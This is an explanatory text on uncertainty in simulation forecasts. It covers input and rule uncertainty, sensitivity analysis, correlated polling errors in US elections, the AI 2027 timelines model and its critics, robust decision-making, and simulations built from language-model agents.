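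## Adding uncertainty about the inputs

Suppose the payment app's modellers aren't sure how strongly residents copy their neighbours, and think weak, medium and strong copying are equally likely. They make 1,000 runs for each, and adoption ends high in 5% of runs with weak copying, 38% with medium (their original assumption) and 62% with strong. Across all 3,000 runs, adoption ends high in 35%.

That is close to the original forecast, but the company has learned that a good measurement of how much people copy each other could move the forecast to 5% or 62%. It couldn't have learned this from more runs with the same inputs. Luck would still affect the outcome however well the company measured the inputs.

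### Drawing inputs, then repeating the run

The general procedure is two-level Monte Carlo. The modeller draws a set of input values θ from a distribution that describes how plausible each value is, then runs the model several times with those values, using a new random seed for each run. The modeller repeats both steps for many draws of θ and pools all the runs into one ensemble.

The law of total variance divides the spread of the pooled outcomes into two parts:

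Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

E[Var(Y | θ)] is the average variance between runs with the same inputs, and it measures chance variation. Var(E[Y | θ]) is the variance of the mean outcome across sets of inputs, and it measures the contribution of input uncertainty.

A hypothetical model has one uncertain input with three equally likely values, which give mean outcomes of 20, 40 and 60. At each value, the runs have a standard deviation of 10, so chance variation contributes 10², or 100, to the total variance. The three means differ from their average by −20, 0 and 20, so the input contributes (400 + 0 + 400)/3, or about 267. The total variance is therefore about 367, which gives a standard deviation of 19.1, and the input accounts for 267/367, or 73%, of the variance.

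Adding uncertainty about the inputs affects the probability of rare outcomes most. If the outcomes for each input value follow a bell curve, the probability of an outcome above 70 is about 0.1% with the input fixed at its middle value. In the pooled ensemble the probability is 5%, and nearly all of the runs above 70 have the highest input value.

The split needs a correction when each input value has few runs, because chance then makes the averages differ more than they should. With n runs per value, the variance of the averages is too large by about Var(Y | θ)/n, so the modeller subtracts that amount. Without the subtraction, an input with no effect can look important. For example, if the variance between runs is 100 and the modeller tries many values of such an input with two runs each, the averages will have a variance of about 50, and the input will seem to explain half of the spread.

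The pooled distribution needs no correction, even with a single run per draw. If only the forecast matters, one run per draw is also the best use of computing time. With the input in the example drawn at random, 1,000 draws with one run each estimate the mean outcome with a standard error of 0.6. Ten draws with 100 runs each use the same computing time but give a standard error of 5.2, because ten draws are a small sample of the inputs, however many times the modeller runs each one. Using 500 draws with two runs each gives a standard error of 0.8 and still allows the modeller to separate variation due to chance from variation due to uncertainty about the input.

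### Where the input distributions come from

Modellers can measure some inputs. A study of 50 patients might give an average infectious period and a standard error, which describes the uncertainty about that average. The spread between individual patients is much larger and belongs in the model as differences between agents. Using that spread as the uncertainty about the average would make the forecast range far too wide.

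Modellers have no data for other inputs, such as the 22 contact parameters in the French COVID-19 model. They then ask specialists for the lowest and highest plausible values and often treat everything in between as equally likely. The width of the forecast therefore depends on the specialists' judgement of how wide these ranges should be.

The remaining option is to estimate the inputs by fitting the model to real outcomes. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) does this and produces a distribution instead of one best value. *No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters* (2021) describes its simplest form, rejection ABC. The modeller draws thousands of input sets from broad ranges, runs the model with each, and summarizes every run by a few statistics, such as the height and date of an epidemic's peak. The modeller compares these statistics with the real ones and keeps the closest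 10% of runs. The inputs from those runs form the new distribution.

Modellers need to keep each accepted set of inputs together. Suppose the data show that an infected person infects 0.2 others a day, but don't show the number of contacts or the risk per contact. Five contacts a day with a 4% risk each would fit, as would 10 contacts at 2% or 20 contacts at 1%. If the modeller drew the contacts and the risk separately, some runs would combine 5 contacts with 1% and others 20 contacts with 4%. The infection rate would then range from 0.05 to 0.8 a day, even though the data put it at 0.2.

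### Parameters that data can't identify

A modeller can test a fitting method by running the model with known inputs, treating the output as real data, and checking whether the method recovers the inputs. *No Free Lunch* did this for nine fitting algorithms on 41 simulation models, 21 of them open-source agent-based models. A score of 1 meant perfect recovery, and 0 meant doing no better than guessing the parameter's average value.

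No algorithm was consistently the best. A regression method called a random forest came first most often, but for only 77 of the 226 parameters that at least one algorithm could recover to some extent. Still, switching from the median algorithm to the best one raised the score by 0.23 on average, while using four times as many runs raised it by only 0.04.

Methods that estimated parameters accurately didn't always give reliable intervals. A version of ABC that uses neural networks was among the better methods for estimating values, but for 85 parameters its 95% intervals contained the true value less than 80% of the time. Rejection ABC estimated values poorly, but its intervals usually contained the true value about as often as they should. Rejection ABC may therefore be safer for a forecaster who mainly wants to carry the uncertainty about the parameters into the forecast.

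Of the 21 agent-based models, 14 had at least one parameter that no algorithm could estimate with a score as high as 0.3, and ten had at least one whose best score was below 0.1. These tests were also easier than fitting a model to real data, because the data came from the models themselves and had no gaps.

An input's effect can be hard to see in a model's output for several reasons. In the Artificial Anasazi model, the birth rate and the age at which women stop having children both affect population growth, so it is impossible to tell from the population's size which is responsible. In a model of Ebola policy, the ability to trace cases had little visible effect because the effectiveness and timing of a serum mattered far more. In a COVID-19 model, the share of people wearing N95 masks varied only between 0 and 5%, which was too little to change the epidemic noticeably.

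Fitting can't narrow the plausible range for a parameter like this, so a forecaster has to keep all of it. Keeping the full range may barely widen a population forecast if nothing else changes. But it could widen the forecast for a policy that changes only one of the parameters whose effects fitting can't separate, such as a programme that changes the birth rate but not the age limit.

In *Monte-Carlo Tests for Identification of Stochastic Agent-Based Models*, Zosh, Dhameja and colleagues recommend running the same kind of test before interpreting a fitted parameter. They add a second test that distinguishes imprecision caused by limited data from imprecision caused by randomness in the model and in the search for the best fit. More runs can reduce only the second kind. In their model of people learning to cooperate in a repeated game, the parameters were recoverable in principle, but only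 some settings of the search algorithm recovered them with reasonable accuracy and precision.

### Sensitivity analysis

With many uncertain inputs, it helps to know which ones cause the spread. Variance-based sensitivity analysis extends the law of total variance to one input at a time. The first-order Sobol index of input i is:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | θᵢ]) / Var(Y)

An input's sensitivity index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned that input's true value. In the example with means of 20, 40 and 60, the index is 0.73. A new survey or experiment would narrow the forecast most by measuring the input with the highest index.

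First-order indices miss effects that depend on combinations of inputs. Suppose two inputs are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the outcome is their product. Knowing one input still leaves the outcome equally likely to be +1 or −1, so both indices are 0, even though the two inputs together determine the outcome. If the first-order indices add up to much less than 1, the remaining variance comes from such interactions or from chance variation between runs. An index also depends on the range the modeller chose for that input, so the mask parameter might have mattered if it had varied from 0 to 50%.

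The best-known test of this kind concerns CovidSim, the Imperial College London epidemic model that helped guide UK government policy in March and April 2020. Wouter Edeling of CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, ran the test with colleagues at several institutions. After talking to the Imperial team, they chose 60 important parameters from the model's 940 and adjusted them by up to 20%, according to CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*.

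Trying just two values of each of 60 parameters in every combination would take more than a billion billion runs. Random draws avoid this problem, because the precision of a Monte Carlo average doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Edeling's team instead used an adaptive method, which adds new values only for the inputs that turn out to affect the result. The team reduced the 60 parameters to 19 in exploratory rounds, then made 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios. Both scenarios combined social distancing, school closures and quarantine, but one imposed them at a much lower level of intensive-care admissions.

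Three parameters accounted for about half of the variance in total deaths in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the looser one. They were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before sick people isolated. The last two describe how people respond to an epidemic, which is hard to measure in advance.

The team also found that the coefficient of variation of the deaths was about three times the average coefficient of variation of the inputs in the stricter scenario, and twice the average in the looser one. The prediction in Imperial's original report was 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. When the team varied the inputs, the average number of deaths was almost double that, and the distribution had a long tail reaching five or six times the original figure.

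Even these wide distributions didn't match the actual number of deaths. In both scenarios, the simulated epidemic started too slowly. Varying the inputs can't correct a wrong rule in the model or a scenario that differs from what the government did.

### Ten regional errors

In the CovidSim test, the team varied each parameter independently. Election forecasters can't do that with polling errors, because polls that are wrong in one state are often wrong in the same direction elsewhere. The strength of this correlation can matter more than the size of the errors.

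Suppose a country has ten equal regions, and the forecast for each has an error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If σ is the standard deviation of each error and ρ the correlation between any two of them, the average of n errors has this standard deviation:

σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

With independent errors, overestimates in some regions cancel underestimates in others, and the national error is 3/√10, or 0.95 points. With a correlation of 0.75, it is 2.64. A hundred regions would hardly help, because the national error can't fall below 3√0.75, or 2.60 points. The last column of the table shows what happens to a candidate with a 2-point lead in the national forecast, if the errors follow a bell curve and the national vote decides the election:

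| Correlation between regions | National error | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 points | 98% |
| 0.25 | 1.71 points | 88% |
| 0.5 | 2.22 points | 82% |
| 0.75 | 2.64 points | 78% |
| 1 | 3.00 points | 75% |

A simulation produces this correlation by drawing errors at two levels. For a correlation of 0.75, each run draws one national error with a standard deviation of 2.6 points and adds it to every region, then adds to each region a separate error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The two variances, 6.75 and 2.25, add up to the original variance of 9.

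When states decide the result, correlation between state errors can raise or lower a candidate's chance of winning, depending on how many states she needs. Suppose she has an 80% chance in each of three states. With independent errors, she wins 99% of the time if she needs only one of them and 51% of the time if she needs all three. A correlation of 0.75 lowers the first figure to 91% and raises the second to about 67%.

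### The 2016 presidential election

In November 2016, FiveThirtyEight's final simulations gave Hillary Clinton about a 71% chance of becoming president, while the Huffington Post's gave her 98%. Both relied mainly on public polls, which put her ahead in more states than she needed, so she could lose only if several of those polls were wrong in Donald Trump's favour. That is very unlikely if polling errors are independent from state to state, but less so if the polls share an error. Correlation between errors wasn't the only difference between the models, but the table shows that it can produce a gap this large even when the models agree on who is ahead.

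Trump then won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Silver Bulletin, the current site of FiveThirtyEight founder Nate Silver, cites 2016 as a year when one party beat its polls across the board, and as a reason forecasters can't simulate each race independently.

Forecasters who correlate errors across states have to decide which states' errors should be correlated. *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection* (2018), which models party support as if it were contagious, simulated the 2016 race 10,000 times with independent noise and 10,000 times with correlated noise. For each correlated simulation, it randomly picked one of three measures of similarity between the states' populations, and similar states tended to shift in the same direction.

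Fifty states make 1,225 pairs, each with its own correlation, but there is only one presidential election every four years. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2021), which covers the making of The Economist's 2020 forecast, acknowledges that there was far too little data to estimate these correlations. The modellers had to make strong assumptions, and they found some errors in the model only after publishing the forecast.

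The polls for the coming election don't show the shared error either, since they would all agree with one another. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) reran a 2016 forecast assuming that polls in every state leaned the same way. The change in the forecast depended largely on assumptions already built into the model, because the data contained no information about the error. It therefore makes sense to publish the forecast under several assumed polling errors, as well as the pooled probability.

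Underestimating shared errors can make a model far too confident. In *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once*, Ebanks, Katz and King (2023) point out that results to which existing models give a one-in-10,000 chance occur almost every year.

### Simulating 2024 and 2026

The errors in a simulation of the 2024 election also tended to go in one direction. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports results from ElectionSim, which uses a language model to simulate voters, with one agent for every thousand real voters. ElectionSim predicted the winner in 46 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.), but on average it overestimated Kamala Harris's share of the two-party vote by 2.3 points, or 4.6 points in the margin. The root-mean-square error across states was 3.8 points, so the average overestimate accounts for 37% of the squared error. Adding agents wouldn't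 have removed this overestimate, because a state with three million voters already has 3,000 agents, which keeps the sampling error below one point if the agents vote independently.

FiveThirtyEight's 2024 model, by contrast, gave Trump about a 30% chance of winning the popular vote, according to its designer, G. Elliott Morris. Trump won it, and a forecast that allows for a shared polling error should produce such results fairly often.

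By the 2026 midterms, several forecasters were describing in detail how their models handled errors shared across races. Each of Silver Bulletin's 40,000 simulations draws a national error for all races, errors for groups of voters such as Hispanics or Catholics, one error for each state and one for each race. The model assumes that errors are less correlated in midterms than in presidential years, when the same two candidates are on every ballot. The Argument's *Split Ticket 2026 Midterms Model* describes a similar structure, with demographic, state and national errors.

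Morris's new site, FiftyPlusOne, estimated the size of each shared error from its model's mistakes. The team reran the model on every election since 2006, using only information available at the time, and collected about 100,000 errors for individual seats and weeks. But these come from only about ten elections, so the team has seen only about ten national errors. The team therefore uses a distribution that makes extreme misses more likely than a bell curve would. Morris notes that a model that treated races as independent would make a 40-seat House swing look almost impossible, though one happens every decade or so.

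The final forecasts agreed about the House but not the Senate. The forecasters tracked by Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, gave the Democrats between an 84% and a 98% chance of winning the House. For the Senate, Silver Bulletin gave them 82%, FiftyPlusOne 79% and The Economist about 50%. Sampling error from too few runs can't explain that gap. Segger (2026), in *Our prediction model for America's midterm elections*, reports that The Economist ran 25,001 simulations, and with that many runs the standard error of a 50% estimate is about 0.3 points. Wider errors alone can't explain the gap either, since doubling all the errors in a simple bell-curve forecast would lower an 82% chance only to 68%. The Economist's central forecast was probably less favourable to the Democrats as well.

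On the morning of the election, Morris also described how a shared polling error would affect the Senate result, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026). If the polls missed as they had in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, Democrats would win 54 seats. If they missed as in recent presidential elections, Democrats would have only 50 and probably fall short of a majority. The difference shows how much of the uncertainty about the Senate came from one unknown number, the size and direction of the shared polling error.

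Democrats won 56 seats, including all six races that the Cook Political Report had rated as toss-ups. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five pollsters' final surveys with the results of those six races and found that every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats. If the races had been six independent coin flips, Democrats would have had a 1 in 64 chance of winning them all. If the errors had instead followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.5 between races, the chance would have been 1 in 7. At that correlation, every number of Democratic wins from zero to six is equally likely, as is every count of red balls in the Pólya urn.

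## Allowing for errors in the model's rules

The runs of a simulation can share an error, just as polls in different states can. Every run in an ensemble follows the same rules, so a mistake in one rule is repeated in every run, even if there are 10,000 of them.

The ten-person rumour gives an idea of how much one rule can matter. Suppose people don't stop when they call somebody who already knows, but toss a coin after every call to decide whether to make another. The exact distributions under the two rules are:

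| People who hear it | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after a failed call | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 4.1% | 7.7% | 14.1% | 22.6% | 27.6% | 18.9% |
| Toss a coin after each call | 3.1% | 3.9% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 7.6% | 11.3% | 17.0% | 23.7% | 23.3% |

The average falls only slightly, from 8.0 people to 7.7, but the chance that the rumour reaches half the group or fewer nearly doubles, from 9% to 17%. A modeller who used the wrong rule in 10,000 runs would report 9%, give or take 0.6 points.

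A modeller couldn't detect the mistake from a large town's data either, because under both rules about 20.3% of a very large population never hears the rumour. The modeller could match that figure and still be badly wrong about small groups.

### The Limits to Growth

Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer who turned to social science, built simulations of companies, cities and eventually the whole world. His world model was deterministic, and its equations linked population, capital, natural resources and pollution. A team led by Dennis Meadows developed the model further for the book *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which sold 12 million copies.

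In the standard run of *The Limits to Growth*, population and industry grow until resources run short, then collapse during the 21st century. When the team doubled the resources, growth lasted longer and ended in a pollution crisis instead. Nobody had drawn these assumptions from a probability distribution, so the share of runs that end in collapse isn't the probability of a collapse. The runs also shared most of their rules. In a 1972 note in *Science*, Robert Boyd added technology to Forrester's model as a quantity that could grow, and the collapse disappeared.

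Forrester valued simulations because feedback in a social system can give a small change large and surprising effects. In *Limits to Simulated Growth*, the computer scientist Recht (2026) replies that, for the same reason, a single poor modelling choice can have such effects too. Forrester concluded from his city model that job programmes, training, federal aid and cheap housing caused urban decline by drawing in more people than the job market could support. Recht is suspicious of how well the results suited Forrester, and thinks a dispassionate observer might say that the simulation matched his politics.

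Recht adds that the doom predicted in *The Limits to Growth* never came. That verdict seems premature, since he says himself that Forrester's work put the end of the world at 2071. Others who compared the book with data judged it more favorably. In 2008 Graham Turner of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found that 30 years of data fitted the standard run better than the book's more hopeful scenarios. In 2021 the analyst Gaya Herrington found that two other scenarios fitted best. One assumes doubled resources and ends in a steep collapse, while the other assumes rapid technological progress and does not.

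These comparisons are weaker support than they look, because they mostly cover years when the scenarios were still rising together. In the logistic curve, the simplest model of growth towards a ceiling, a population at 5% of its ceiling grows 95% as fast as one with no ceiling. Decades of good fit to the rising part of a curve therefore provide little evidence about when or whether it will turn.

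### A growth curve that reaches infinity

Forecasts of artificial intelligence face the same difficulty. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) supports the scenario by simulating when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

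The simpler of its two methods extends a trend measured by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. This length is the AI's time horizon. Each simulation run draws its uncertain parameters from lognormal distributions, which exclude negative values and have a long upper tail. It then advances day by day until the time horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. One of the two main forecasters set that threshold at about six weeks of work and the other at ten years.

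The time horizon started at 15 minutes, and the first doubling took 4.5 months in the median case. Each forecaster gave roughly 40% probability to a curve on which every doubling takes the same time, and about as much to one on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the second curve, the total time for n doublings is a geometric series:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

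However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 45 months:

| Doublings | Growth in time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About a thousandfold | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 | About a millionfold | 90 months | 40 months |
| 40 | About a trillionfold | 180 months | 44 months |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that this curve fixes much of the answer in advance. Even if AI started with a time horizon of a nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years, it would get there before the end of 2029. The limit depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%, and the original simulation never varied the 10%. At 5%, the limit would be 90 months, and at 20%, less than two years.

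The past data weren't enough to determine which curve was right. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points, and both fit almost equally well. By 2030, one had reached an infinite time horizon, while the other had reached only a few months. Six curves with different rationales, none of which titotal endorsed, gave predictions for the arrival of the superhuman coder that ranged from less than a year away to never.

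titotal also ran the model backwards, which is a useful test of rules when there is little data. It implied that AI research in 2025 was going about 66% faster than in 2022. But one of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

### The reply and the revisions

The mismatch came from a bug. According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing it made the median arrival date about nine months later. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few smaller ones, moved one forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

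But the group defended the accelerating curve and would now give it more weight. An AI that can do everything people can do, however long it takes them, has an infinite time horizon. The horizon can only reach infinity if its growth becomes faster than exponential at some point. The group also expects long tasks to depend on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which should carry over from one long task to the next.

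The forecasters answer the nanosecond example by arguing that if doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should also start with a much longer doubling time, which moves the whole curve to the right. That seems fair, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should take 10% less time. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later tried to estimate this reduction from his own coding experience. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks implied about 7%, and comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, those figures would put the limit at 64 and 15 months respectively. The group settled on a median of 8%, partly because 30% fitted the past badly.

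In December 2025 the group replaced the simulation. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, had since moved his median for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027.

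Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted, and later revised that to about 75%. So titotal could be right that the growth curve lacked support, even though the dates it produced weren't wildly wrong.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that help from AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. The December revision had lowered much the same quantity.

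Everyone who wrote the update now expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

One of their methods keeps only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, much as the payment-app company discarded runs that didn't match its user count. The median date for the automated researcher in those runs is February 2027. But when something happens that an ensemble gave a probability of under 4%, there is reason to doubt the model's rules, and filtering the runs doesn't change those rules. Lifland and colleagues also looked for errors in the model's parameters and structure, but came to no strong conclusions.

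Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, explains the same speed-up with different rules. He argues that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, in which case AI would account for less of the acceleration. He also objects to the model's next step, from automated AI research to general superintelligence. Collecting data in other fields might delay that step, and METR's report contains no evidence about this either way.

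In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that Anthropic was getting a one-time gain from training models to reason, which OpenAI had got a year earlier. Progress would then continue at the new speed without accelerating further. One more data point can't easily distinguish this explanation from the accelerating curve, but several more years of data could.

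### Using more than one model

Forecasters can allow for errors in a model's rules by running several models with different rules and pooling their results. Suppose three models give probabilities of 10%, 30% and 80% that a hospital will overflow. The average is 40%, but the differences between the three figures are at least as informative, because they show that the answer depends on which rules are right. Forecasters should therefore publish all three figures along with the average.

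Models can also have different weights. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability it assigned to what then happened. Suppose two models start with equal weight, and one assigned an event a 4% chance while the other assigned it 20%. If the event happens, the second model's share of the weight rises to 20/24, or 83%. After five such events, it would be 99.97%.

The weights always add up to 100%, though, even if every model is wrong, so the second model may get most of the weight only because its rival was worse. Past fit can also mislead, as it did when the land-use model with an invented lakeshore beat the correct one.

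It takes less work to change one rule at a time within a single model, as in the rumour example, and refit the model after each change. If the forecast barely changes, the modeller can stop worrying about that rule. When Lifland revised the AI 2027 model in May 2025, he let the 10% vary and tested what happened without the accelerating curve. This method works only for rules that somebody thinks to question. It also misses the effects of changing several rules together, and 20 optional rules have more than a million possible combinations.

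### Models with the same ancestors

Ten models that agree may provide less evidence than two independent models would. By the formula for correlated polling errors, averaging ten models whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.8 independent models would.

Models become correlated when modellers borrow each other's code, fit to the same data or learn the same theory. In *Using agent-based simulation to inform policy*, Edmonds and ní Aodha (2019) describe how a model spreads because it is easy to reuse, and others then take its popularity as a sign of quality. They think agent-based models are especially risky to reuse, because with so many assumptions it is hard to notice when one no longer holds.

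AI 2027's more complex method was meant as an alternative to the simple one, but it reused the same growth curves and calculation of research speed-ups. A mistake in either part would affect both methods. The bug that titotal found was in the speed-up calculation.

The group's newer forecasts have a similar problem. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made three estimates of when AI could automate coding, one from time horizons, one from the speed-up AI gives to programmers, and one from company revenue. The three dates were close, which they called a "somewhat encouraging sign" that the forecast was robust. But all three estimates fed into the same model of how AI progress speeds up, so their agreement couldn't test that model, which was the source of the November surprise.

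The November update lists six methods, whose dates for the automated researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028. One is a simplified version of the main model, and another is the main model with its runs filtered. Several depend on METR's report or on Anthropic's figures about its own work. If those figures exaggerate the speed-up, that one error makes several of the six dates too early.

Independent evidence may have to come from outside the models. Edmonds and ní Aodha describe how, during the 1980s, Canada's fisheries department kept reporting that cod stocks off Newfoundland were growing, while inshore fishermen insisted they weren't. In 1989, revised models indicated that earlier estimates had been too high by up to a factor of two. The government closed the fishery in July 1992, and 30,000 people lost their jobs that day. Taking the fishermen's catches seriously would have helped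 much more than running the stock model again.

### Widening the forecast by judgement

A forecaster can also allow for the possibility that all the models are wrong. Suppose a model gives a disaster a probability of 0.1%. The forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the rules are badly wrong, and that the disaster would then have a probability of 5%. The combined probability is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%. That is about six times the model's estimate, and about 85% of it comes from the forecaster's guess. The rarer the event, the more such a guess can dominate the result.

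AI 2027 published an "all things considered" forecast that adjusted the simulation for geopolitics and the economy. titotal complained that the forecasters gave no further information about how they had made the adjustment. They could at least have published both distributions and given a reason for each change.

Widening a forecast doesn't protect against every surprise. In August 2026, Lifland's 80% range for the date of automated coding ran from June 2027 to October 2070. That range spanned 43 years, but METR's estimate of the current pace of progress still surprised the group three months later. A forecaster has to widen the distribution for each outcome that matters, and even then may leave out events that no model includes.

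### Decisions without agreed probabilities

When nobody can defend a set of probabilities, Robert Lempert of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, would instead use an ensemble to help find a policy that does tolerably well in most of the futures people can imagine. He and his colleagues use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where people don't know, or can't agree on, which model is right, how likely the different inputs are, or how to value the outcomes.

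The analyst runs a proposed policy through thousands of combinations of inputs and rules, then finds the futures in which it fails and works out what they have in common. The analyst then changes the policy to deal with those failures and tests it again. Analysts often measure performance by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done.

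The payment-app company can try this. As before, each percentage point of unmet demand costs it two units of money, and each point of idle capacity costs one. It could buy equipment for 15% of residents or for 75%. It could also rent, which would always match demand but cost an extra 0.6 units for each point used. A model in which residents can abandon the app might end at 40%, so the company tests that future too. The regrets are:

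| Plan | 10% adopt | 40% adopt | 80% adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy for 15% | 0 | 26 | 120 |
| Buy for 75% | 60 | 11 | 0 |
| Rent | 1 | 0 | 38 |

Renting never costs more than 38 units above the best plan, so it is the safest choice if the company has no idea which future is likely. The company can work this out without using probabilities.

Edmonds and ní Aodha, who criticise modellers for claiming to predict complex social systems reliably, similarly propose using agent-based models to discover ways a policy could go wrong. In the cod fishery, that would have meant looking for conditions under which the planned catch could destroy the stock. titotal likewise advises people to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI.

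The AI Futures Project agrees with that advice but finds it hard to apply without numbers. Extreme uncertainty could mean that advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years, or it could mean giving some weight to AI executives who expect it soon, and these call for very different plans. The group gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which takes years to become worthwhile. A person who ignores AI because it is too speculative is in effect assuming that it is far away, while one who avoids all long commitments is assuming that it may be close. The group argues that it is better to write down a rough probability that others can criticise.

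This is a good objection to any claim that robust planning avoids judgements of likelihood altogether, because somebody still has to decide which futures to include. If the company had left out 80% adoption, buying for 15% would have looked fairly safe. If it had counted success across ten versions of the low-adoption future and one of the high, a plan that failed only under high adoption would have done well in "most futures". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants plans that work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027, but he also puts the chance of an automated AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%. It would be odd to prepare equally for a future he thought had a one-in-a-million chance.

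The two approaches work well together if the company calculates how likely a future would have to be to change its decision. Suppose we leave out the middle future and let p be the probability of 80% adoption. Renting costs 6(1 − p) + 48p on average, and buying for 75% costs 65(1 − p) + 10p. Buying for 75% is cheaper than renting only if p is above about 61%, and buying for 15% is cheaper than renting only if p is below about 1%.

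The company should rent at any probability between those two limits, so it doesn't need to know whether 38% is exactly right. The model gave 5% with weak copying between neighbours and 38% with medium copying, and renting is the right decision in both cases. Strong copying gave 62%, just above the upper limit. Unless the company can rule out strong copying, it could pay for a better measurement of how much residents copy each other, or rent anyway and accept that buying might have been slightly cheaper.

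## Running populations of language-model agents

The payment app's modellers had to guess how strongly residents copy their neighbours. They could instead describe each resident to a large language model, tell it how many neighbours already use the app, and ask whether this resident would install it. The answer becomes the resident's decision. The simulation still has a rule for copying, but it is now inside the language model, where the modellers can't read it, and rewording the question may change it.

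### How a simulated voter decides

In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) built a social network of about 20,000 language-model agents to rerun a Facebook experiment on voter turnout. Each agent has a place in a real Twitter network and a persona, a description of a person's age, job, education and so on, drawn from US census data. One language model chose each agent's interests and close friends, and another gave it a political label such as "moderate swing voter". The label includes how likely the person is to vote, which keeps the agent from changing character between calls to the model.

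When an agent logs in, the program writes a prompt that begins with the persona. Language models keep nothing from one call to the next, so the program adds a summary of the agent's last session and its last stated intention to vote. It then adds up to five posts, each with its author's public profile and any likes from people the agent follows. The model replies in a fixed format that lists which posts to like or answer, whom to follow, how likely the agent is to vote (from 0 to 4) and when it will next log in. The program carries out these actions, which change what other agents see. On election day, each agent answers 1 for voting or 0 for staying at home.

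Other simulations give agents more to remember. In the simulated town in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), each agent has a record of past events, a diary that it writes and rereads, and a list of its relationships with the other agents.

### Where the chance comes from

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

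Suppose a model gives "cooperate" a 90% probability and "defect" 10% at a temperature of 1, or odds of 9 to 1. At 0.7, the odds become 9^(1/0.7), or about 23 to 1, and the agent cooperates 96% of the time. At 0.3, the odds are about 1,500 to 1. Lowering the temperature can therefore make the runs agree more closely, although nothing about the simulated society has changed. No setting is known to match the randomness of real people, so the modeller has to compare the spread of outcomes across runs with human data.

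Chance also enters through the order in which agents act and who meets whom. In Shirani and Bayati's simulation, the random seed affects which of three versions of GPT-4.1 runs each agent, when agents log in, and who receives a campaign message.

Fixing the seed may not reproduce a run with language-model agents. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, ask modellers to document how the company hosting a model batches and routes requests, because this can change the model's answers. The same problem makes common random numbers harder to use, since the modeller can give two policies the same starting population but not always the same draws inside the language model.

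### What a run costs

Shirani and Bayati ran each of their five conditions five times. This took more than 3 million calls to OpenAI's models, with jobs that ran for about 30 hours on 128 processor cores. With five runs, the 95% confidence interval for an average extends about 1.2 standard deviations on either side.

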